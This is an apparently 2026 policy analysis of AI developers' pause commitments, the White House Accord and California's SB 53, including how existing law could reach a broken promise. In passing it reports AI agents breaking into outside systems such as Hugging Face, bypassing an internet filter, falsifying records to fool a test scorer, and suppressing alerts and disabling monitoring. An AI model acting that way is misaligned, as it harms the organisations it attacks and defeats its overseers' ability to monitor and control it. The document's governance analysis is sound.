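Anthropic had published a more detailed promise eight months earlier. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The last version to include that promise was *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Under it, Anthropic tested models against a list of capability thresholds, such as the ability to significantly help someone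 with a basic scientific education make a biological weapon. Anthropic would treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model fell well short.

A model that crossed the weapons threshold needed a package of protections called ASL-3, which guards against misuse and theft of the model's weights. If ASL-3 was not ready, Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those were not enough, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights. It also promised that if a model still in training proved at least as capable, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, made these decisions and told the board. About once a year an outside reviewer was to check whether Anthropic had followed its procedures, but not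 whether its judgements were right.

Anthropic mostly kept to this policy but also loosened it. In October 2024, it admitted in its public log of revisions (Anthropic, 2026) that it had finished one set of tests three days after its three-month limit. It then extended the limit to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025, it activated the ASL-3 protections and narrowed the security standard, which no longer had to stop employees with access to the systems that handle model weights. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level comes mainly from large numbers of people misusing an unguarded model, so theft by one of a few trusted employees would add little. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made it in the month when it first had to meet the standard.

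OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of capability, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release. For a model at the Critical level, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. A model reaches the Critical level in hacking if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A group of senior staff makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

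On a literal reading, the halt ends once OpenAI has written a standard, although the framework separately requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. OpenAI also expected to revise the document before any model became Critical, so the halt clause was partly a placeholder. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review in the newsletter AI Lab Watch, found the 2025 edition better organised than its predecessor but concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards generally do not state how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

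Both companies included an exception in case a rival was careless. Anthropic's was in a footnote. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protections, or was about to, and so put the world at serious risk, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI's clause is stricter. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released such a system, judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also remain more protective than the rival, a condition stressed in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, but this requires little if the rival has almost no safeguards.

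All three promises depend on what a model can do, or on how much risk its developer thinks it poses, not on whether an incident has occurred. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy listed hacking ability only as a subject for "ongoing assessment", not as a threshold, and the edition that replaced it has no hacking threshold either. So Anthropic's models could break into outside organisations without triggering its pause commitment.

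### How Anthropic changed its promise

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* turned the demanding protections for future models into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic said it could not commit to following alone. Anthropic put its own plans in a published roadmap of goals, which it described as "not hard commitments". It still promised to delay development, but only in two situations and only for "highly capable" models, meaning those that could do or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams.

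| Anthropic's safeguards fall short, and... | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead of every rival | Pause | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All close rivals have strong safety measures | Pause | Delay until it matches or exceeds them |
| A close rival is careless | Pause, unless Anthropic decides to lower its requirements | No promise to delay |
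| Anthropic cannot tell what its rivals are doing | Pause | No promise to delay |

The last row is the most important, because a company rarely knows how safe its competitors' unreleased models are. Under version 3.0, Anthropic has to wait only if there is "clear evidence" that no competitor is close, or "strong evidence" that all of them are careful. Anthropic concedes that it will often be unable to tell, and that uncertainty now releases it from a promise that used to hold despite it.

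Anthropic's main argument is that one company's pause may achieve nothing. If a careful developer stops while others continue, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. In a post published the same day, Anthropic (2026) added that it had turned out to be hard to tell whether models had crossed the thresholds. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but the tests did not prove that they were dangerous. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive. Anthropic also noted that the federal government had made little progress on safety rules. Some protections may also be impossible for a single company to achieve, and Anthropic cited a report from the research institute RAND that judged the strictest security standard for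 model weights "currently not possible".

Anthropic deserves credit for admitting the problem when it could have defined its future safety levels so that they were easy to meet. It must also now publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and its board and an outside trust must approve any report that relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous.

Critics saw the revised policy as a retreat. Transformer headlined its report *The end of voluntary pauses*, and Semafor wrote that Anthropic had eased its restrictions to avoid slowing development. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, anticipated the reaction in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might if others made no similar commitments, but he accepted that readers could easily have thought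 it had made a binding promise.

The footnote confirms Karnofsky's reading of the old text, but it applied only if a rival had crossed a threshold without protections, or was about to. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It withdrew the general promise because it expected to need the exception. Any developer could reason the same way, and if each believes that it is the careful one, none of them will stop. Anthropic says that its first policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months. If so, its example could presumably also weaken other companies' promises.

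The new policy is in tension with the Seoul promise, which Anthropic signed. Anthropic can reply that signatories may change their approach if they explain why, which Anthropic did at length. A state regulator would probably have little to enforce either, because Anthropic handles the legal requirements of California's SB 53 in a separate compliance framework.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by 8 July. In April, after readers raised the point, it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) states that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" even where it had not promised to. Nobody could show that Anthropic had broken this commitment, since it can consider a pause and decide against one.

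Other edits changed the triggers. The threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to apply to models that could significantly help a team such as a moderately funded group of experts. Since May it has applied to models that can stand in for scarce, world-leading specialists. The model must now be more capable, but the weapon's effects need only be comparable to those of COVID-19, rather than far worse. In July Anthropic decided that faster AI research alone would not cross the research threshold if overall progress in AI held steady or slowed. The remaining promises to delay depend on the research threshold, so changing its definition also changes when Anthropic has to stop.

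### The pauses of 2026

In each of these cases the company itself decided to stop.

| Pause | What it covered | Did a written commitment require it? | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from July | Hacking tests, and higher-risk training environments for several weeks | No | Anthropic restarted after adding controls; some environments were still paused on 31 August |
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning for models it meant to release | Possibly | The two weeks passed |
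| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Possibly | OpenAI restarted it on 28 August |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | No clear requirement | Unclear whether it has ended |
| OpenAI, September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Possibly | No end reported |

Anthropic paused hacking tests and some reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and is scored on the results). This went beyond its written promises, because neither of the situations in which it had promised to delay had arisen. The pauses support Karnofsky's view that a company can be cautious without a hard rule. But they were short and partial, and they don't show what Anthropic would do if stopping meant losing its place among the leading developers.

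OpenAI's August pauses are harder to classify. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the Critical level in hacking, Reuters reported. Its 2025 framework requires extra safeguards during development even for a model that OpenAI only forecasts will become Critical. On 18 August, the company announced the two-week halt in reinforcement learning, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had also held back its largest planned run.

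The framework calls for a halt to development, but OpenAI stopped only particular kinds of training for limited periods. On 1 September, four days after restarting the large run, it published *Path to Astra* (2026), which named Astra as its first model rated Critical in hacking. Two days later it began releasing Astra to selected customers. This sequence fits the 2025 wording only if OpenAI had specified its Critical safeguards by then or had replaced the rule. OpenAI wrote the rule, judged when it applied and could rewrite it, so an outsider would find it hard to prove a breach.

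The September pause was the broadest. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around a filter that should have kept it off the internet and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that run. The company said it would also pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Inference with tool use means running a model that can operate other software. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer.

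This wording leaves unclear which models were the "most capable" and whether training without tools could continue. Most press reports mentioned only a pause in training. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. The pause therefore has no required end date, and no outside party judges whether OpenAI has met the condition.

Holding back a release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, is usually easier to justify to investors than stopping research. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. OpenAI's framework could have required the delay, because it bars the release of High and Critical models without sufficient safeguards and counts misbehaviour by the model itself as a risk. But outsiders learned of the decision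 from a newspaper and can't tell whether OpenAI was following its framework or being ordinarily cautious about a faulty product.

### Why each company may prefer to continue

Two developers can both want a pause and still fail to agree on one. Suppose companies A and B must each decide whether to pause a risky line of training. In the table, the first number is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters at first.

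| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both companies pause, they avoid the danger and neither loses ground, so each gets 3. If only one continues, it takes customers and staff from the other and gets 4, while the company that paused gets 0. If both continue, they share the danger and neither gains a lead, so each gets 1.

If company B pauses, company A gets a payoff of 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. A therefore does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both continue and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both paused. A promise to pause doesn't change this if neither company can see whether the other is keeping it.

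Verification lowers the average reward for cheating. Suppose inspectors have a probability *p* of catching a company that secretly continues training, early enough for the other company to restart its own. A company that is caught gets 1 instead of 4, so cheating is worth 4 − 3*p* on average, compared with 3 for keeping the promise. If the other company pauses, pausing is the better choice when *p* is above one third. If *p* is one half, cheating is worth 2.5.

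Even with good inspectors, A still gains nothing by pausing first if it expects B to continue whatever happens, so the companies also need a way of starting together, such as an agreed date. A law could remove that difficulty. If it reliably imposed a penalty worth more than 1 for continuing, pausing would be better for each company whatever the other did.

The same payoffs can explain why OpenAI and Anthropic paused alone in 2026. An incident makes continuing less attractive to the company that had it, because another break-in could damage its systems and bring lawsuits or stricter laws. If this lowers A's payoff from continuing by 2, A gets 2 by continuing if B pauses and −1 if B continues. Pausing gives A 3 and 0 in those cases, so A pauses whatever B does. Once A has repaired its controls, the original payoffs apply again. On this account, companies will make short pauses to fix their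 own faults much more readily than long ones to reduce a danger they all share.

Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay are conditional on what competitors do, which protects it from pausing alone, but they include no inspection to check whether the condition holds. Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must justify the safety of their systems and whether their arguments are adequate. Those third parties would need to see training inside private data centres, which is difficult even for the company concerned. OpenAI found this in July when it tried to shut down every version of the model behind the Hugging Face attack.

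## The White House Accord of September 2026, and the existing law that can reach a broken promise

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Companies that make burdensome promises need a way to start together and somebody to inspect them, and the Accord offers a little of both. It deals with the checks that each company should run on itself and contains no promise to pause.

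### The text, clause by clause

The signatories begin with the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. They add that companies training and deploying frontier models need controls that keep the technology behaving as intended, with any issues "promptly identified and resolved", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). "Promptly" is the only indication of how fast anyone should act, and an "issue" could be anything from a faulty log to a break-in at a hospital supplier.

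Four layers of controls and audits follow. Internal controls should monitor what a model can do and how well it is aligned, during both training and deployment, in areas such as hacking, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that a company's models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects this clause to the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would contradict this clause more plainly than any other. The 2023 White House commitments asked companies to test models for hacking ability, but not to keep those tests away from other people's computers.

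Each company should also empower an internal team to check that the controls work and that any issues are "remediated". This most naturally means that the team repairs the control. If an AI agent changed a supplier's delivery dates, the supplier could argue that the resulting harm is also an issue, but the text contains no commitment to contact the supplier.

An independent external auditor or evaluator should then assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". The company decides what it intends, so an auditor could approve a weak control that works as designed. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects more broadly that companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

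Finally, an independent board committee should receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and make sure the problems they find get fixed. This could be the strongest layer, because directors can usually dismiss a chief executive. It is weaker at Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors.

The reports go no further than the board, and no clause requires a company to notify a victim, report an incident to an authority or publish an auditor's findings. The Accord sets no deadlines and, as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out, imposes no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of supervision. Google's seven weeks of public silence about its break-ins would not have breached any of the four layers.

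### Why "should" differs from "will"

CFIUS, the US government committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks, can approve a deal on condition that the companies accept restrictions. By law, these agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. Connor Martin, a former deputy director of CFIUS, applies this test to the Accord in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. He finds promising ideas in the Accord but concludes that it leaves others to create the conditions that would meet the test.

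Hiring an outside auditor could be effective, since somebody other than the company's own staff would examine the controls. Outsiders can partly verify this commitment, because a reporter can ask whether the auditor exists. But they can't judge whether the controls are "robust" when the Accord doesn't define the word, an omission that the AI governance specialist Luiza Jarovsky noted in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. The auditor and the board do the monitoring, and no official sees what they see. Nobody can enforce the arrangement, whereas CFIUS can fine a company that breaches an agreement with it.

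Martin's sharpest criticism is of the verbs. The signatories wrote that "we believe each company should implement" the four layers. He says any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should" because they make the sentence impossible to falsify. A company with no auditor on 1 January 2027 would have broken its word if it had written "we will hire an auditor by 31 December", but not if it had written that it believes companies should have auditors. Martin finds "will" only where the companies say they will meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

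He is right about that sentence, but a little hard on the document as a whole. It ends with the statement that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not a law requires it, which is firmer than a belief. But the commitment has no date, so it is still difficult to say when a company has failed to keep it.

The promise to hold meetings may give the companies some protection from antitrust enforcement. Competitors who agree on how to develop their products risk breaking antitrust law, and Amodei had asked the government to relax those rules for safety work. Martin thinks Trump's signature could signal that federal enforcers would not act against the companies, but the signature would not stop a state or a private company from suing.

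Martin also argues that the Accord does not change the companies' commercial incentives. A company will move money and staff into safety only if another dollar spent there earns as much as another dollar spent on more capable models. According to a leaked filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic had an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion. A company in that position has strong reasons to keep selling better models, whatever its chief executive believes it should do.

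### The case for the Accord

According to the National Law Review, the Accord matters because large technology companies have endorsed a familiar principle of regulation, that managers should not be the only judges of whether their own controls work. Banks and listed companies already undergo independent audits. Audits may also suit AI better than detailed technical rules, which could quickly become obsolete and which officials may not know enough to write.

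Zuckerberg called the Accord "a significant positive step", which is more interesting from him than it would be from Amodei, who was already asking for regulation. Parts of the Accord are not new for Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's earlier safety policy provided for an outside reviewer, and a committee of OpenAI's board already oversees decisions on dangerous models. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised them before. The Accord probably adds most at the companies that had made the fewest commitments.

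The Accord could also become law. Its text allows for that, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering giving it legal force. But *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the day of the signing, Vice-President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. It would therefore be unwise to count on binding rules from this White House soon.

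### What the signatories have done since

At the signing, Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and said he would name somebody to oversee the agreement. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the group will align federal agencies' work on AI and has until about 1 February 2027, 120 days after the announcement, to report on the technology's dangers and benefits. That role is different from supervising the six companies, and the law firm mentions no power to inspect or punish them.

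The administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December, 65 days after the signing, and the White House then announced dates for each layer.

| Layer | What the Accord asks for | What the companies agreed on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models and keep them out of other people's systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
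| Internal team | Check that the controls work and repair faults | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Assess the controls independently | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Receive reports and see that faults are repaired | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

These dates, from CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), are an improvement, because in January anybody will be able to ask each company who its auditor is. However, the companies only "aim" to have the board committees meet, and the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards for the controls they will assess. Standards for the audits themselves are further off. TNOnline's *EUA* (2026) reports that the companies stressed the need to develop them and agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body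 that already runs a private channel for sharing information about threats. As of July, neither Nvidia nor xAI was among its six members.

Neither outlet names an auditor or mentions a deadline for notifying victims. An auditor could report in February that a company's controls work well, and the company would still have made no commitment about whom to notify if those controls fail.

### The pledges to admit embedded evaluators

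Two of the signatories had already promised more. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, called for outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of development, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied on X that his company would do the same. Musk wrote "Dario is right" but made no commitment for xAI.

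An embedded evaluator could help with incident response because they work on site. They might see an alert the week it was raised and ask why the test was still running, which would have been useful at OpenAI on 27 June. A periodic auditor who arrives in the autumn can find that staff mishandled an alert in June, but too late to help with the response.

The value of an outside evaluator depends on details that Amodei and Altman left open. The evaluator would need to see internal alerts as well as finished models, and someone other than the company would have to choose the evaluator or at least make dismissal difficult. For victims, the most important term is whether the evaluator may contact an affected organisation or a regulator if the company does not. An evaluator bound to secrecy could only complain internally if a company waited 29 days before telling Australia.

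Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in practice. Its agreement with METR on the break-ins during testing resembles embedded evaluation, but it was temporary. The two had signed it by 9 September, before Amodei's pledge. METR and Redwood Research's work at OpenAI ended with a report in August. It is unclear whether either company has since admitted a permanent evaluator. The dates agreed in December apply only to the auditors.

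According to Nautilus, Amodei thought the most effective course was to regulate all American frontier developers, with compulsory transparency, outside audits and permanent embedded evaluators. The Accord he signed two and a half weeks later contains nothing about embedded evaluators. The critic Gary Marcus noted that it also contains nothing about slowing down.

### How existing law can reach a promise

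A company that breaks a voluntary promise may also break a law that applies to everyone. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, has similarly argued that existing law already punishes negligence. Critics replied that it does so only after the damage, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports. To sue for negligence, a victim also has to know who broke in, and most victims of the 2026 incidents learned that from the developer. Courts are also often reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss when the parties have no contract.

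Four other bodies of law deal more directly with statements that turn out to be false.

**Deception under federal law.** Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces, prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a representation or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

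OpenAI said of its search for past incidents, "We err on the side of notification." If its staff again waited a month before telling a victim, the FTC would first need to show that this statement was misleading. One slow notice would hardly prove that, but a series of them, or an internal instruction to wait, might. The FTC would then ask how a reasonable customer understood the words. A business choosing an AI agent could fairly take them to mean that OpenAI would tell it about a break-in without long delay. To show that the statement was material, the FTC could rely on its presumption that express claims about a product matter to buyers, though OpenAI would answer that nobody subscribes to ChatGPT because of how the company treats people who aren't its customers.

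The Accord's wording helps the FTC a little. The signatories wrote that the four layers would give their customers and the public confidence in the technology, so they can't easily claim the promise was never meant to influence customers. A company that signed with no intention of hiring an auditor would have misstated its plans to customers. But one that meant to hire an auditor and later changed its mind would be much harder to pursue.

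The usual remedy is an order to stop the deception, often with outside assessments for years afterwards. A fine generally comes only if the company then breaks the order. In 2012, for example, Facebook settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises by accepting an order, and it paid no penalty. In 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that order. Since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, the agency has found it harder to recover money for the people a company deceived. Victims can't sue under section 5 themselves.

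Section 5 also forbids unfair practices, even when a company has made no promise. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury to consumers that they could not reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. An AI agent's break-in to a company's server would probably meet the condition about avoidance. It is less certain that the FTC could treat the server's owner as an injured consumer, and a finding of unfairness would still concern the break-in, not late notice of it.

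On 30 September, the day after the Accord, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was conducting an industry-wide inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. The FTC can compel documents without accusing anyone of breaking the law, and it may close an inquiry without explaining what it found. Unlike the Accord, this inquiry could give officials access to the companies' records without the companies' permission. The president, who praised "self-policing", appoints the FTC's commissioners, so it is uncertain how hard they will press.

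Most states have a consumer law that is their own version of section 5. Attorneys general can often seek civil penalties for a first violation, so a state suit is a more immediate threat than a federal one. In Texas the penalty can reach $10,000 for each violation, and the state has already used consumer law to sue OpenAI. Fifty attorneys general are also less likely than one federal agency to share the White House's preference for self-policing.

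These laws work best for people who bought something. Under the Texas statute, a private plaintiff must have sought or acquired goods or services, and a business with assets of $25 million or more does not qualify, so the dialysis supplier in the invented case could not use it. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice. On the day of the signing, a legal nonprofit in California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, Nautilus reported. If the nonprofit relies on that law, it could have to defend its standing to sue before any court considers OpenAI's conduct. An attorney general would not have to show a loss of money or property to sue.

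**Securities law.** Investors can sue a company over a material false statement made in connection with the sale of its securities, including the shares of a private company. In most cases they must show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth, that they relied on the statement and that it caused their loss. A developer that told investors it notified every victim within three days, while its staff knew otherwise, could be liable if the truth came out and the shares fell.

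Courts usually dismiss claims based on vaguely optimistic statements, and "robust internal controls" is close to that. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an omission does not support a claim under the main anti-fraud rule unless it makes something else the company said misleading. A developer that never mentions incidents is therefore better protected than one that describes them badly. Even a successful claim compensates the shareholders, not the organisation whose server an agent broke into.

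A stock-market listing would make these promises legally riskier to break. When a company sells shares to the public, investors can sue it over a material misstatement in its registration statement without proving intent. Anthropic's lawyers will presumably read every sentence about safety in its prospectus with that in mind, and may check that each promise is true or remove some of them.

A public pledge is rarely a contract, because nobody gives the company anything in return for it. Courts sometimes enforce such a promise anyway if somebody reasonably relied on it and suffered as a result. But a victim that doesn't know about the intruder can't have relied on the company's promise to notify it, for instance by deciding not to search its own logs.

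A customer can turn the pledge into a contractual obligation by copying it into the purchase agreement with a deadline. Governments could do the same when they buy AI services. Third parties could enforce such a clause only if the customer and developer had meant to give them that right, so a customer that cares about third parties has to write the right into the agreement. Developers would probably resist this, since the number of possible claimants has no obvious limit.

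All these routes make it easier to penalise a company for breaking a specific promise than a vague one, and none of them requires a company to promise anything. A careful lawyer would therefore advise a client to publish less, or to replace "within 72 hours" with "where appropriate", the phrase OpenAI chose in August.

### Bills in Congress

Congress could require audits and incident reports directly, and members of both parties have proposed it. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had a draft called the Great American AI Act. OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that the blueprint proposed a "reverse federalism" that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. The day before OpenAI published it, Trump had signed an executive order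 on advanced AI, part of an effort that month to set up voluntary government reviews of frontier models before release.

The Accord did not speed up legislation. Within a day of the signing, Senate opponents blocked one of the bills on mandatory review and incident reporting. By late 2026, none of the federal bills that would compel developers to accept audits or report incidents had become law.

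Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has suggested a smaller change that would require the outside auditors to report to a federal agency. This would give the auditors' reports an official recipient, which the Accord lacks, and use auditors the companies have already agreed to hire. The agency could then at least compare one company's controls with another's.

If Congress turned the Accord's present text into law by replacing every "should" with "shall", the six companies would have a legal duty to maintain controls, an internal team, an auditor and a board committee. The law would still not require them to tell victims or the public about a break-in, because the Accord has no provision for notifying either.

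## California's SB 53, a reporting duty that did not cover the break-ins

Laws on deception, securities and contracts can punish a false promise, but they don't require a developer to report a break-in by its AI agent. Since 1 January 2026, California has required developers to report some incidents. The state office that receives the reports says the Hugging Face break-in was not an incident that had to be reported.

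Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) succeeded a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), and he signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law requires developers to report critical safety incidents and separately requires the largest ones to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

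### Who must report, and to whom

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, has more than $500 million in annual revenue is a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties.

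Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the Office needs to include only the date, a short description of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as critical, and whether it arose from the company's internal use of a model. The Office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those filed by the public.

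A large developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The statute sets no penalty for a smaller frontier developer that fails to report. This could matter if a well-funded start-up trains a very large model before it has many customers.

The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office and the attorney general may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to security and trade secrets. The statute does not require anyone to tell the victim. From 1 January 2027, the Office must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. If it receives only one or two reports a year, it will struggle to include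 anything useful without identifying the company.

Secrecy also doesn't protect a company from the state. SB 53 doesn't stop regulators from penalising a company on the basis of its own compulsory report, a protection the Australian parliamentary committee wanted.

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

Much of the definition depends on the term "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

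| Kind of incident | What the statute requires | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Interference with model weights | Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or taking them, with death or bodily injury as a result | No death or injury |
| Catastrophic harm | Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | An unsupervised cyberattack, but no injuries and no reported loss near $1 billion |
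| Loss of control | Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but they injured nobody |
| Deception of the developer | A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

Two of the four kinds of incident require a death or an injury, so an agent that damages only computers and data cannot meet them, however many organisations it breaks into. The catastrophic-harm definition does count damage to property, including intangible property, but its $1 billion threshold is high. For comparison, Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* noted that Nvidia agreed in September to buy all of Hugging Face for $12.93 billion.

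Only the deception definition could plausibly have covered the break-in. The statute mentions evaluations only in that definition, so if a model escaped during a test and injured somebody, its developer would still have to report it. Press accounts have been less precise. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, described the reporting duty as limited to incidents outside an evaluation.

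Even in the deception definition, the exclusion covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", where "this behavior" means deceiving the developer. OpenAI's test measured hacking ability, not whether the models would deceive OpenAI, so the exclusion probably did not apply.

The other conditions are harder to meet. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had falsified some records and aimed to fool the test's automatic scorer. OpenAI could answer that a scorer is neither a control nor a monitor, and that the false records looked like small experiments. The state would also have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially greater risk of a catastrophe. An autonomous break-in at another company is some evidence of that, since an unsupervised cyberattack is one of the statute's three routes to catastrophe. But the statute does not specify how large an increase must be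 to count as "material", and the developer is the first to judge.

Other OpenAI incidents arguably fit the deception wording better. On the German programmers' site, agents shared ways to hide what they were doing. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That was everyday use inside the company, not an evaluation. To be reportable, either case would still have to involve deception and demonstrate increased catastrophic risk. The reports are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

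The reporting duty also depends on the model's size. Anthropic has said that one of the models in its break-ins was not a frontier model. The statute encourages developers to report incidents involving non-frontier models but does not require it, so Anthropic would have had no duty to report that model's actions even if they had killed someone.

### The hearing of 10 August

On 10 August, two California Assembly committees held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity that they had scheduled before the break-ins became public. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). He said the public's knowledge about OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta came from voluntary disclosure. The Office had since briefed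 frontier developers on their obligations under SB 53.

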